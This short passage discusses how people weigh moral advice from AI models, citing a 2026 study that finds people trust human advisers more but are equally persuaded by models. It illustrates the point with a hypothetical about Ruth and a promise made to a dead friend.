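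A person can use a model's reasons without treating it as a peer. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish being convinced by the reasons a model gives from deferring to it. In one of their studies, people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than models but were equally persuaded by both in everyday dilemmas. If a model merely tells Ruth that promises to the dead do not bind, she has little reason to change her mind. If it points out that her friend's last letter released her from the promise, she can check this by reading the letter.
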